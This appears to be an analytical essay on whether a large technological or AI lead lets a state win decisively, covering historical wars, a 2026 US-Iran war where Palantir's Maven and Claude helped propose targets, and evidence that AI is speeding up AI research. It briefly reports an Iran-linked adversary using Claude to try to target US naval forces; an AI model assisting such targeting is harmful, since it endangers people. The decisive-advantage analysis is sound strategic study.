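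Kokotajlo does not think technology was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, because they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience in strategy and diplomacy. If he is right, the conquests are stronger evidence that a small group can take over a large society than that better weapons alone are enough to do so.

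### Omdurman, 1898

The gap in weapons explains almost the whole result at Omdurman, in Sudan. The Mahdists, an Islamic movement, had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. The British general Herbert Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops against them, with 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxim machine guns, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*. Ten steamers on the Nile carried more artillery and machine guns. The Mahdist leader, the Khalifa, had around 50,000 men.

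On 2 September the Mahdists charged across open ground. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* reports that even Egyptian troops with obsolete rifles stopped them about 450 metres away, well beyond the effective range of the best-armed Mahdists. About 10,000 Mahdists died. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 434 wounded, many of them in an unnecessary cavalry charge.

By Lanchester's square law, each of Kitchener's 25,800 soldiers had to be roughly four times as effective as each Mahdist to beat an army of 50,000. By the same law, the numbers of dead imply that they were roughly 360 times as effective, counting the artillery and gunboats.

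Kitchener also had to get his army there. In 1897 his engineers built a railway across some 370 km of desert, which bypassed a long bend of the Nile and carried supplies and disassembled gunboats. In 1883 the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 that had modern rifles and artillery but was short of water and deep in hostile country.

The Khalifa had some warning of what modern weapons could do. In April 1898 his army lost 3,000 men killed at the Atbara river, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Omdurman*, yet five months later it attacked in the open by day at Omdurman. It might have done better at night or in the city's streets. But the Mahdists had no industry to make modern guns and no foreign power to supply them.

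Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia spent years buying rifles and artillery from Europe, including some from Italy. When Italy invaded, he beat its army at Adwa in 1896 with around 100,000 men, most of whom had rifles. Ethiopia kept its independence for another 40 years.

War History Online's *Battle of Omdurman* explains that Britain wanted to protect its position in Egypt and keep France out of the region. Britain achieved both aims. The Khalifa escaped and was at large until November 1899, but his state was gone. Britain governed Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until 1956. It needed very few British officials, partly because it left local chiefs in place. It let a sultan rule Darfur, in the west, until 1916.

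### The Gulf War, 1991

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both use the Gulf War to describe what a lead in AI might bring. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove it out the following February. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) cites a press report that American officials had expected 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. About 240 coalition troops died in the fighting.

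Iraq's losses are much less certain. According to US Department of Defense figures from March 1991, Iraq lost 3,700 of its 4,280 tanks and 2,600 of its 3,110 artillery pieces, and about 71,000 of its soldiers were captured. Early estimates of Iraqi military deaths went as high as 100,000. The US Air Force's survey, as summarised by PBS, estimated 10,000 to 12,000 deaths in the air campaign and up to 10,000 in the ground campaign. The Independent reported that the analyst John Heidenrich thought the total might be as low as 1,500, which would still be six times the coalition's losses.

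Many people concluded from the Gulf War that technology now decided wars. Malkasian describes why in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*. Stealth aircraft and cruise missiles crippled Iraq's air defences, guided bombs then wore down its army for weeks, and the ground war that followed took 100 hours.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, found that this explanation left out too much. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back. US Marines in 1960s tanks had losses as low as army units with the newest tanks. Biddle attributes the result to new technology combined with Iraqi mistakes that coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit.

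His main example is a battle in a sandstorm on 26 February, at a map line called 73 Easting. An American regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to enemy fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles didn't stop shells, and they showed where the tanks were because they were the only features on a flat plain. The Iraqi outposts also gave no warning, so many crews were probably in air-raid shelters when the Americans arrived.

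Analysts later simulated the battle on a computer, changing one or two factors at a time. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let the American gunners see through the blowing sand.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
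| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

When both mistakes were corrected in the simulation, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, but correcting only one hardly helped the Iraqis. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, adds that the simulated Iraqis were as skilled as American troops in every other respect. The real Iraqi army would have had to fix dozens of faults, so the results also show that an army facing a large technological lead has to be nearly perfect to survive.

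The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better troops alone would have been enough to win. He cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired from close range and still lost badly. Biddle replied that the Iraqis there shot poorly, with at least 76 tanks scoring no more than 11 hits, and that they still destroyed four of the best American tanks. Other critics gave most of the credit to air power, or to the coalition's much better knowledge of where forces on both sides were.

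Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Biddle wanted to explain why so few coalition soldiers died, and Press why the victory was so one-sided. Press is probably right about who would win, since the coalition had more troops and complete control of the air. But heavier losses might have weakened American support for the war.

Iraq was also unusually isolated. The Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, supported the United Nations resolutions against it, and an embargo cut off its trade. The coalition had more than five months to build up its forces at Saudi ports and airfields, and Iraq barely interfered.

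The coalition aimed to free Kuwait, whose people wanted the Iraqis gone, and stopped once it had done so. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, and removing him took a second war and a long occupation. Malkasian writes that China and Russia adapted by building air defences and long-range missiles to prevent a similar air campaign, and that the American armed forces no longer expect to dominate the air as they did in 1991.

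### The atomic bombs and Japan's surrender

In August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later, killing about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Japan could not reliably shoot down the bombers and had only days to respond. It announced its surrender on 15 August.

Japan had already lost the war by any normal standard before the United States dropped the atomic bombs. American submarines, aircraft and mines had sunk most of its merchant ships, so it was running out of fuel and food. Firebombs had burned large parts of more than 60 cities, and a single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed perhaps 100,000 people. The atomic bombers took off from Tinian, a Pacific island that American troops had captured the year before, and without the long war of attrition they would have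 had no base within range of Japan.

Historians disagree about whether the atomic bomb or Soviet entry into the war did more to make Japan surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to this attack, since Japanese leaders had been hoping that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. Sadao Asada argues that the bomb mattered more because it let the army accept defeat without admitting that it had fought badly. Even after both shocks, Japan's six-man war council split three to three over the terms, and the emperor had to decide.

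The emperor's own explanations don't settle whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack did more to bring about Japan's surrender. His broadcast to the nation mentioned the "new and most cruel bomb", while his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. The two events came too close together to separate their effects with confidence. The bomb very likely shortened the war, perhaps by months, but the Allies were already winning.

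The United States gained nearly everything it wanted. It occupied Japan for almost seven years and rewrote the country's constitution, though it let the emperor keep his throne. Japanese officials carried out most of the occupation's orders, so the occupation took far fewer resources than ruling a hostile country would have.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 and 2023

Ethnic Armenians had controlled Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan, since winning a war there in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked in September 2020 with Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Azerbaijan won in 44 days. An opinion piece in Common Dreams cites this victory as an example of technology deciding a war, though it describes the war as taking a matter of days.

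In the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, Azerbaijan sent old biplanes over the front without pilots. Armenian air-defence crews gave away their positions by firing at the biplanes, and Azerbaijani drones then destroyed the air defences. After that, the drones could attack tanks, guns and reserves far behind the line. But Azerbaijani infantry captured the key town of Shusha, partly by climbing the cliffs below it, while fog kept many drones away.

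The technological gap between Azerbaijan and Armenia was moderate. Azerbaijan had bought most of its advantage abroad within a few years, and it also had three times Armenia's population and spent more than three times as much on its armed forces. About 3,800 soldiers died on the Armenian side and about 2,900 on the Azerbaijani side, a ratio of 1.3 to one, compared with more than 200 to one at Omdurman.

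Russia arranged a ceasefire in November 2020. Azerbaijan got back the districts around Nagorno-Karabakh and part of the region itself, and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved into the rest. From December 2022 Azerbaijan blockaded what remained. It attacked again on 19 September 2023, and the local Armenian forces surrendered within 24 hours. Russia, busy in Ukraine, did not intervene, and neither did Armenia. More than 100,000 people, nearly the region's whole population, fled within about a week.

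Azerbaijan gained control of all of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, with nobody left there to resist its rule. Its use of drones in the 2020 war made this possible, but hunger and isolation also contributed much to the final victory. The same Turkish drones helped Ukraine in the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. By that summer, Russian air defences had largely driven them away from the front.

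### What the decisive cases have in common

These winners usually had a very large technological lead over an isolated enemy that had little time to adapt. They could also occupy the territory they had taken or settle for a limited aim.

| Loser | Technological gap | Loser's outside help | Time to adapt | What the winner gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aztecs, 1521 | Very large | None | Two years | Nearly 300 years of rule |
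| Incas, 1533 | Very large | None | Decades, if later resistance counts | Nearly 300 years of rule |
| Mahdists, 1898 | Very large | None | Years, but no industry | Control of Sudan until 1956 |
| Japan, 1945 | Very large, for the bomb | None | Days | A seven-year occupation |
| Iraq, 1991 | Large | Almost none | About six months | The liberation of Kuwait |
| Karabakh Armenians, 2020–23 | Moderate | Little, then none | Six weeks, then three years | The whole territory |

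Nagorno-Karabakh fits the pattern poorly, because the technology gap was only moderate and the losers had almost three years between the two attacks. The Inca case also fits poorly, because the Incas learned to use captured horses and gunpowder and still lost. The only condition present in every case is that the losing side was isolated. By contrast, North Korea had China's support, North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons, the Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, and Ukraine has had Western support.

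These cases all ended in victory for the side with a large technological lead, so they cannot show how often such a lead brings victory. A state can start with far better weapons and still fail, as Italy did at Adwa and the United States did in Afghanistan.

For AI, the size of the lead matters most. Plenty of evidence shows that moderate advantages rarely decide wars between capable states, so a few months' lead in AI models is a poor reason to expect domination. That evidence applies much less to a lead as large as Kitchener's at Omdurman. If AI made one side hundreds of times as effective as the other, that battle would be a better guide than the trench warfare of 1914 to 1918.

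No state has ever had such a lead over a great power that was still at full strength, let alone one with nuclear weapons. The Khalifa could not build a Maxim gun, whereas China already builds AI models and drones. A state that expected AI to give it a victory as one-sided as Omdurman would have to gain an enormous lead over a rival that was watching and working on the same technology. It would also have to keep that rival from finding allies, or win those allies over to its own side, as Cortés did.

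## The 2026 war between the United States and Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they had about as large a technological lead as any state now has over a big country. Iran had no nuclear weapons and few modern aircraft, and its economy was about a hundredth the size of America's. It was also the first major war in which the American armed forces used a large language model to help choose targets. Nine months later, the Iranian government is still in power and still disrupting a sea route that was open before the war.

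### Aims that changed

On the first day, President Trump said the purpose of the war was regime change. He and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called on Iranians to overthrow their government. They also wanted to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons and to destroy the missiles that could reach Israel and American bases.

By the summer, the American government was mainly asking for a nuclear agreement and free passage through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reports that the United States wanted Iran to promise publicly not to attack ships or charge them tolls. Ships had used the strait without tolls before the war, so the United States was now trying to undo one of the war's effects.

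Iran at first wanted to survive and make the attacks stop, but its aims grew, and by September it had set seven conditions for peace. It has not published the full list. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026), officials' statements indicate that Iran wants an end to the war on all fronts and to the American blockade and sanctions, as well as the return of its frozen money, compensation, guarantees against another attack and new arrangements for the strait.

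### From February to December

Some writers use "39-day war" to mean the main air campaign, which ended with a ceasefire on 8 April. Others count the whole conflict, which has lasted nine months because no ceasefire has held.

| Period | Main events |
|---|---|
| 28 February to 8 April | The United States and Israel bomb Iran, which attacks Israel, American bases and the Gulf states and closes the strait |
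| 8 April to 17 June | A ceasefire holds loosely, but the United States blockades Iranian ports from 13 April and Iran keeps restricting the strait |
| 17 June to 8 July | A memorandum lifts both blockades, but the two sides trade strikes again in late June |
| July | Iran attacks three ships, Trump declares the ceasefire over and heavy fighting resumes |
| August | Fighting slows, and the deadline for a final agreement passes on 17 August |
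| September to early December | The two sides trade smaller attacks, and the United States blockades Iran and escorts tankers |

The governments announced the June memorandum on the 14th, and the two presidents signed it on the 17th. Sources date it from the 14th to the 18th, the date in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Under the memorandum, the two countries had 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions, but they soon disagreed about who controlled the strait.

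On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed a peace agreement. Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, replied that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States met all seven conditions, according to *Iran Will Not Make Concessions to US on Opening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. On 5 December the Iranian foreign minister said talks were still possible if the Americans were serious.

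Estimates of how much traffic through the strait has fallen vary widely. An Iranian naval commander told state media that it had dropped from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, a fall of about 95%. Another count put traffic in mid-November about 65% below its pre-war level. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, says it escorted more than 1.5 billion barrels of oil through the strait between June and late October. That would be roughly 10 million barrels a day, or half the normal flow. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, but even the American figure implies a serious disruption. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) also reports Iran's claim that two more tankers hit mines on 29 November.

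### The first 39 days

The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. They were meeting in person because American and Israeli deception had led them to think no attack was close. Paul Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes over the next 39 days, or over 330 a day. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region.

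By one analyst's count, Iran launched 480 ballistic missiles on the first day but only 40 a day by about 10 March, and its drone launches fell just as steeply. This is good evidence that the bombing greatly reduced the threat, but the Americans could not end it. At 40 missiles a day, Iran would have launched more than 1,100 over the remaining four weeks, about half of the total.

According to Scharre, Iranian attacks killed seven American service members, destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, and hit several radars. In May the Congressional Research Service counted 42 aircraft lost or damaged, but Iran did not cause all American losses. A Kuwaiti pilot, for example, shot down three American F-15s by mistake. Iranian missiles killed 24 civilians in Israel. By late October the Pentagon had acknowledged 23 American deaths since February.

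Iran suffered far more than the United States, losing its leaders and much of its navy. Its government estimated that the first 40 days cost $270 billion, about 90% of a year's economic output. The Pentagon estimates that the United States had spent $48.3 billion by November, less than 0.2% of its annual output, although this excludes at least $5 billion of damage to bases.

### What AI did

The main AI system was the Maven Smart System, a digital control platform made by the software company Palantir. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 150 data sources and also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account based on people who knew the programme. According to the account, the system proposed hundreds of targets during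 the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also helped assess the damage after the strikes.

Central Command's spokesman described a more modest role for the software, telling Manson that AI did the first screening of incoming data, which freed human analysts to check the results and do the harder analysis. The two accounts are compatible, because a system can propose a target without deciding to attack it.

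According to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American reporting, about 20 people with AI could do in hours the targeting work that had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command's chief called the attack nearly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. A hundredfold saving in analysts therefore came with roughly a doubling in the scale of attack, and part of that doubling was due to the weeks the Americans had spent moving aircraft and ships to the region. Once software could find targets this fast, the number of aircraft and bombs limited the scale of the attack.

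Faster targeting also does not correct bad information. On the first day, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Money.bg reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation traced the strike to outdated coordinates, and that the school had been separate from a neighbouring military site since about 2017. It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the target. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that human analysts still have to know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is harder when there are a thousand recommendations a day.

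In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says the bigger problem is that the military uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could identify a missile launcher or a headquarters, but it was not built to predict whether destroying one would bring down Iran's government or reopen the strait.

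American access to this technology was also neither fully secure nor exclusive. Hours before the bombing began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The armed forces kept using Claude because they relied on it too heavily to stop at once. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) describes an Anthropic report that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

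### How the United States ran down its missiles

The United States depends on two types of interceptor to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot interceptors cost $3 million to $4 million each and defend a fairly small area, while THAAD interceptors cost up to $12 million each and work at higher altitudes. The Pentagon keeps the size of its stocks secret, so most published figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

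The table's estimates for the two interceptors are CSIS's from July and come from Winkie and Cohen's *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle* (2026). The Tomahawk estimates are CSIS's from May and come from TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* (2026) and Ynet. Most of the production figures and refill dates come from Gulf News' *Pentagon ramps up munitions output amid depleted stockpiles from Iran war*.

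| | Patriot | THAAD | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war | about 2,200 | 452 | about 3,100 |
| Fired | 1,370 to 1,470 by late July | 174 to 218 by late July | more than 1,000 by May |
| Deliveries expected in 2026 | 240 to 500 | none | 180 to 207 |
| Planned production per year | 2,000 | 400 | more than 1,000 |
| Stock back to its pre-war level | mid-2029 | end of 2029 | 2029 to early 2031 |

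CSIS has changed its estimates of US interceptor stocks considerably. In April it estimated that the United States had started with about 2,330 Patriots and fired 1,060 to 1,430 of them, and had started with about 360 THAADs and fired 190 to 290, as Uncrowned Armory summarises. That left at least 900 Patriots and 70 to 170 THAADs. In July CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 THAADs were left, despite further fighting, because it had raised its estimate of the original stock. Its estimate of the Patriots left fell to fewer than 827.

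The number of THAAD interceptors left is uncertain. Sources told CNN in July that CSIS's figures were close to the Pentagon's own, but later reports said the army had used nearly 80% of its interceptors. If it started with 452, it would have about 90 left.

CSIS published another update on 10 November, while Trump was considering a return to full-scale war. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, describes some stocks as in good shape, others as not, and a few as critically short. For example, short-range bombs dropped by aircraft are plentiful, but the missiles that would matter most against China are not. Fletcher (2026), in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*, covers a CSIS report from the same month with a similar warning about China.

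CSIS has also become more pessimistic about how long rebuilding will take. In April its analyst Mark Cancian expected replacement to take one to four years, according to *US at risk of running out of missiles* (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026). By May CSIS expected it to take at least three years for Patriots, THAADs and Tomahawks, and said the problem was time rather than money (AP, 2026). The American armed forces currently receive 20 Patriots a month. At that rate, replacing about 1,400 would take nearly six years. At the planned rate of 2,000 a year, it would take less than nine months. But a new Patriot order takes about three and a half years to deliver, and a THAAD order nearly four and a half. Cancian said in July that the missiles then arriving had been paid for in 2023, according to *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (Military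 Times, 2026).

To rebuild its stocks, the government has signed contracts since June worth about $117 billion for these three missiles, more than twice what it says the war has cost. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production and funding to what the armed forces need. The Pentagon had also not put any office in charge of rebuilding the stocks, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

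CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* reports that the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, warned two months before the war that stocks of both interceptors would stay critically low until 2030. The Pentagon calls claims of shortages false. CSIS partly agrees with the Pentagon. Its *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* finds that enough munitions remain for any plausible scenario in the war with Iran.

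That judgement may be too reassuring. On 24 July, when Trump was considering a major escalation, General Dan Caine, the country's most senior officer, warned him about the dwindling stocks. Trump then announced a pause in the strikes. Caine raised other objections too, so the shortage may not have been the reason for the pause. But a president who must also keep missiles for possible wars with China and North Korea can run short of those he is willing to fire long before the stocks are empty.

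### What the United States got for its strikes

| Aim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overthrow Iran's government | Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him within ten days, and few soldiers defected |
| Prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon | Iran has no known bomb, but no agreement covers its enriched uranium |
| Destroy Iran's missiles | Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles |
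| Reopen the strait (added later) | Ships get through in much smaller numbers, many with an American escort |

The missile figure is an American intelligence estimate that the Wall Street Journal reported on 15 November and Homeland Security News Wire cited in *America Cannot Destroy Iran’s Missiles. China’s Will Be a Far Greater Challenge*. According to CSIS's July figures, the United States had at most about 1,100 Patriot and THAAD interceptors to use against these missiles, and crews often fire two at one missile. But Israel and the Gulf states also have interceptors, and Iran has been firing far fewer missiles than it did in March.

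People who consider the campaign a success can point out that it killed Iran's leader, wrecked its navy and damaged its nuclear sites and weapons factories. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, quoted in Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles*, described a "significant degradation" of Iran's forces but warned that Iran still had thousands of missiles and drones. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, judged that the air defences had largely succeeded, because the attacks that got through could not slow American operations. Very few Americans have died compared with the 4,500 who died in the Iraq war.

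The economic pressure may also still work. According to Okaz's *بزشكيان يتحدث عن الحل السلمي.. إيران تتمسك بالشروط السبعة*, the US Treasury says Iran has not loaded any oil onto ships since 25 August, and one Treasury official called Iran's attacks on shipping a desperate reaction. Iran has not obtained the compensation, sanctions relief or end to the blockade that it demanded.

Scharre concluded in June that the United States had not achieved its objectives despite being far more powerful by every measure. He thinks its technological dominance is fading because it lacks the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and guided weapons. Events since then have mostly supported his conclusion about the war. His explanation is less convincing, because the United States was well ahead of Iran in AI and Iran could stay in the war without matching that lead.

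The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the war's aims. The United States largely achieved its military aim of weakening Iran for some years. It has so far failed to replace the government or dictate peace terms, and it has made the situation in the strait worse. As long as inspectors cannot verify where the uranium is, it is impossible to say whether the damage to Iran's nuclear programme will last.

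### Why the lead did not bring more

Adaptation did the most to limit what the United States gained. Iran had spread out its missiles and authorised local commanders to keep fighting if they lost contact with headquarters, so killing its leaders did not stop the launches. It attacked radars early to weaken the defences, and rebuilt some of its missile production under bombardment. Above all, it offset its weakness in the air by attacking shipping. The Washington Institute counted 33 attacks on ships in November, according to Okaz. Iran had not given in under more than 330 American strikes a day, but about one attack a day on shipping, together with mines, was enough to keep most ships away.

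Attrition mattered mainly in air defence. Iran's cheap drones and plentiful missiles used up interceptors that cost far more. By late July, American commanders were reportedly letting some missiles fall on empty parts of their bases to save interceptors. The loss of interceptors didn't stop the Americans from bombing Iran, but it made a long campaign riskier.

Supply had a smaller effect on the bombing itself. Bases in the Gulf let American aircraft reach Iran easily, but the bases were also within range of Iranian missiles, which damaged 274 structures at 24 sites in six months. The United States had to bring in munitions from Asia and Europe, which weakened its position elsewhere. Because its factories produce munitions slowly, the shortage will last for years.

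Politics put the largest aim out of reach. Netanyahu said in March that "You can't make a revolution from the air", but neither he nor Trump was willing to send an army to Tehran. Occupying Iran would take about 1.8 million soldiers and police, by the rule of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. The war was also unpopular and made fuel more expensive. In October Trump ruled out new strikes until after the midterm elections on 3 November, which his party lost heavily, partly because of the war. Iran's leaders had more at stake because they were fighting for their own survival, much as Mack's theory would predict.

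In the Gulf War of 1991, the coalition used a large army for a limited aim. By contrast, the United States and Israel tried in 2026 to change the government of Iran, a country of about 90 million people, with air power alone. A ground invasion might have overthrown that government, as one did in Iraq in 2003, but the Americans would then have had to occupy a country with more than three times Iraq's 2003 population.

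## Whether far more capable AI would remove these limits

Moderate leads rarely decide wars between capable states, but some people expect superintelligence to provide a lead as large as Kitchener's at Omdurman. If they are right, most evidence from past wars would be a poor guide.

AI could produce such a lead by speeding up AI research, then weapons research, and then production, as robots build weapons and more robots. There is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but much less evidence about its effect on weapons research and production.

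### AI that helps to build better AI

Each better model can help researchers build the next one. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose AI takes a year to become twice as good, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and so on. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process first. If every doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and progress slows down.

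Limited computing power might also slow research. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so AI researchers without extra chips may find fewer improvements than past progress suggests. Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the effect is probably small (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

The evaluator METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its main finding was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration (reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding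 Up the Teams Building AI*). But the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

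Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they overestimated this threefold, their work sped up far more than the company's models improved. Something other than the employees' working speed probably still limits progress, perhaps computing power or the time experiments take. METR nevertheless saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

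The change is sharper in OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. It calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics.

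OpenAI attributes most of the sevenfold change to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, so the figure does not mean that AI made research seven times as fast. The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that two years of delayed work came together at once. Loss is also an incomplete measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models had become much more capable. Those gains came mostly from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same objection on behalf of Anthropic.

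Measurements of ordinary research work show steady but uneven gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing some of the code that runs finished models. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI's performance on real tasks inside companies is well below popular forecasts, and that the gap is growing.

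Faster research also does not necessarily widen a lead, as Kokotajlo found when he corrected his own argument. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did so about a year later, which let Anthropic catch up. Both speedups may have come from the same new way of training models to reason, not from AI's help with research. So far, AI has probably sped up progress at leading companies by less than a factor of two, and no company has used this to get far ahead of the others.

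### Weapons research and robotic production

There is much less public evidence on weapons research, partly because so much of the work is secret. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer within minutes, but a weapon has to work in mud and salt water and under fire. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists the usual objections: new weapons need physical experiments and a lot of energy, armed forces may struggle to integrate them, and the weapons may fail in the field.

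Producing a new weapon can take far more money than designing it. More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% to the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. Simulation can replace some testing. The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without explosive tests since 1992, but its computer models draw on more than 1,000 earlier tests, a record that a completely new weapon would lack.

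Some researchers still expect technological progress to become far faster. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely if companies keep scaling up AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These forecasts are about technology in general, and AI experts may know little about building ships or testing missiles.

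The country with the best AI does not have the most factory robots. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, about 295,000 of them in China and 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China also makes around 90% of the strong rare-earth magnets that many robots' motors need.

If robots could build more robots, better AI might eventually outweigh a late start. Suppose a rival begins with eight times as many robots and doubles its stock every year, while the leader in AI doubles its own every six months. The AI leader catches up after three years and has eight times as many robots as its rival after six. If both double at the same speed, the AI leader never catches up. These rates are invented. Today's robots cannot expand factories, mines and power stations without many people.

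### How much of a one-year lead would survive

The next calculation also rests entirely on assumed numbers. One state gets an AI that makes military research ten times as fast, and its rival gets an equally good one a year later. In that year the leader makes ten years of ordinary research progress and the rival makes one, so the leader's designs are nine years ahead. With a lead of seven months, about the average gap between American and Chinese models, its designs would be just over five years ahead.

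But research is only part of producing a weapon. In the table, a new generation of weapons normally takes ten years, and each must be in service before work starts on the next.

| Step | Ordinary pace | Research ten times as fast | Other steps also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Testing | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Building factories | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
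| Fielding and training | 1 year | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Total | 10 years | 5.5 years | 3 years |
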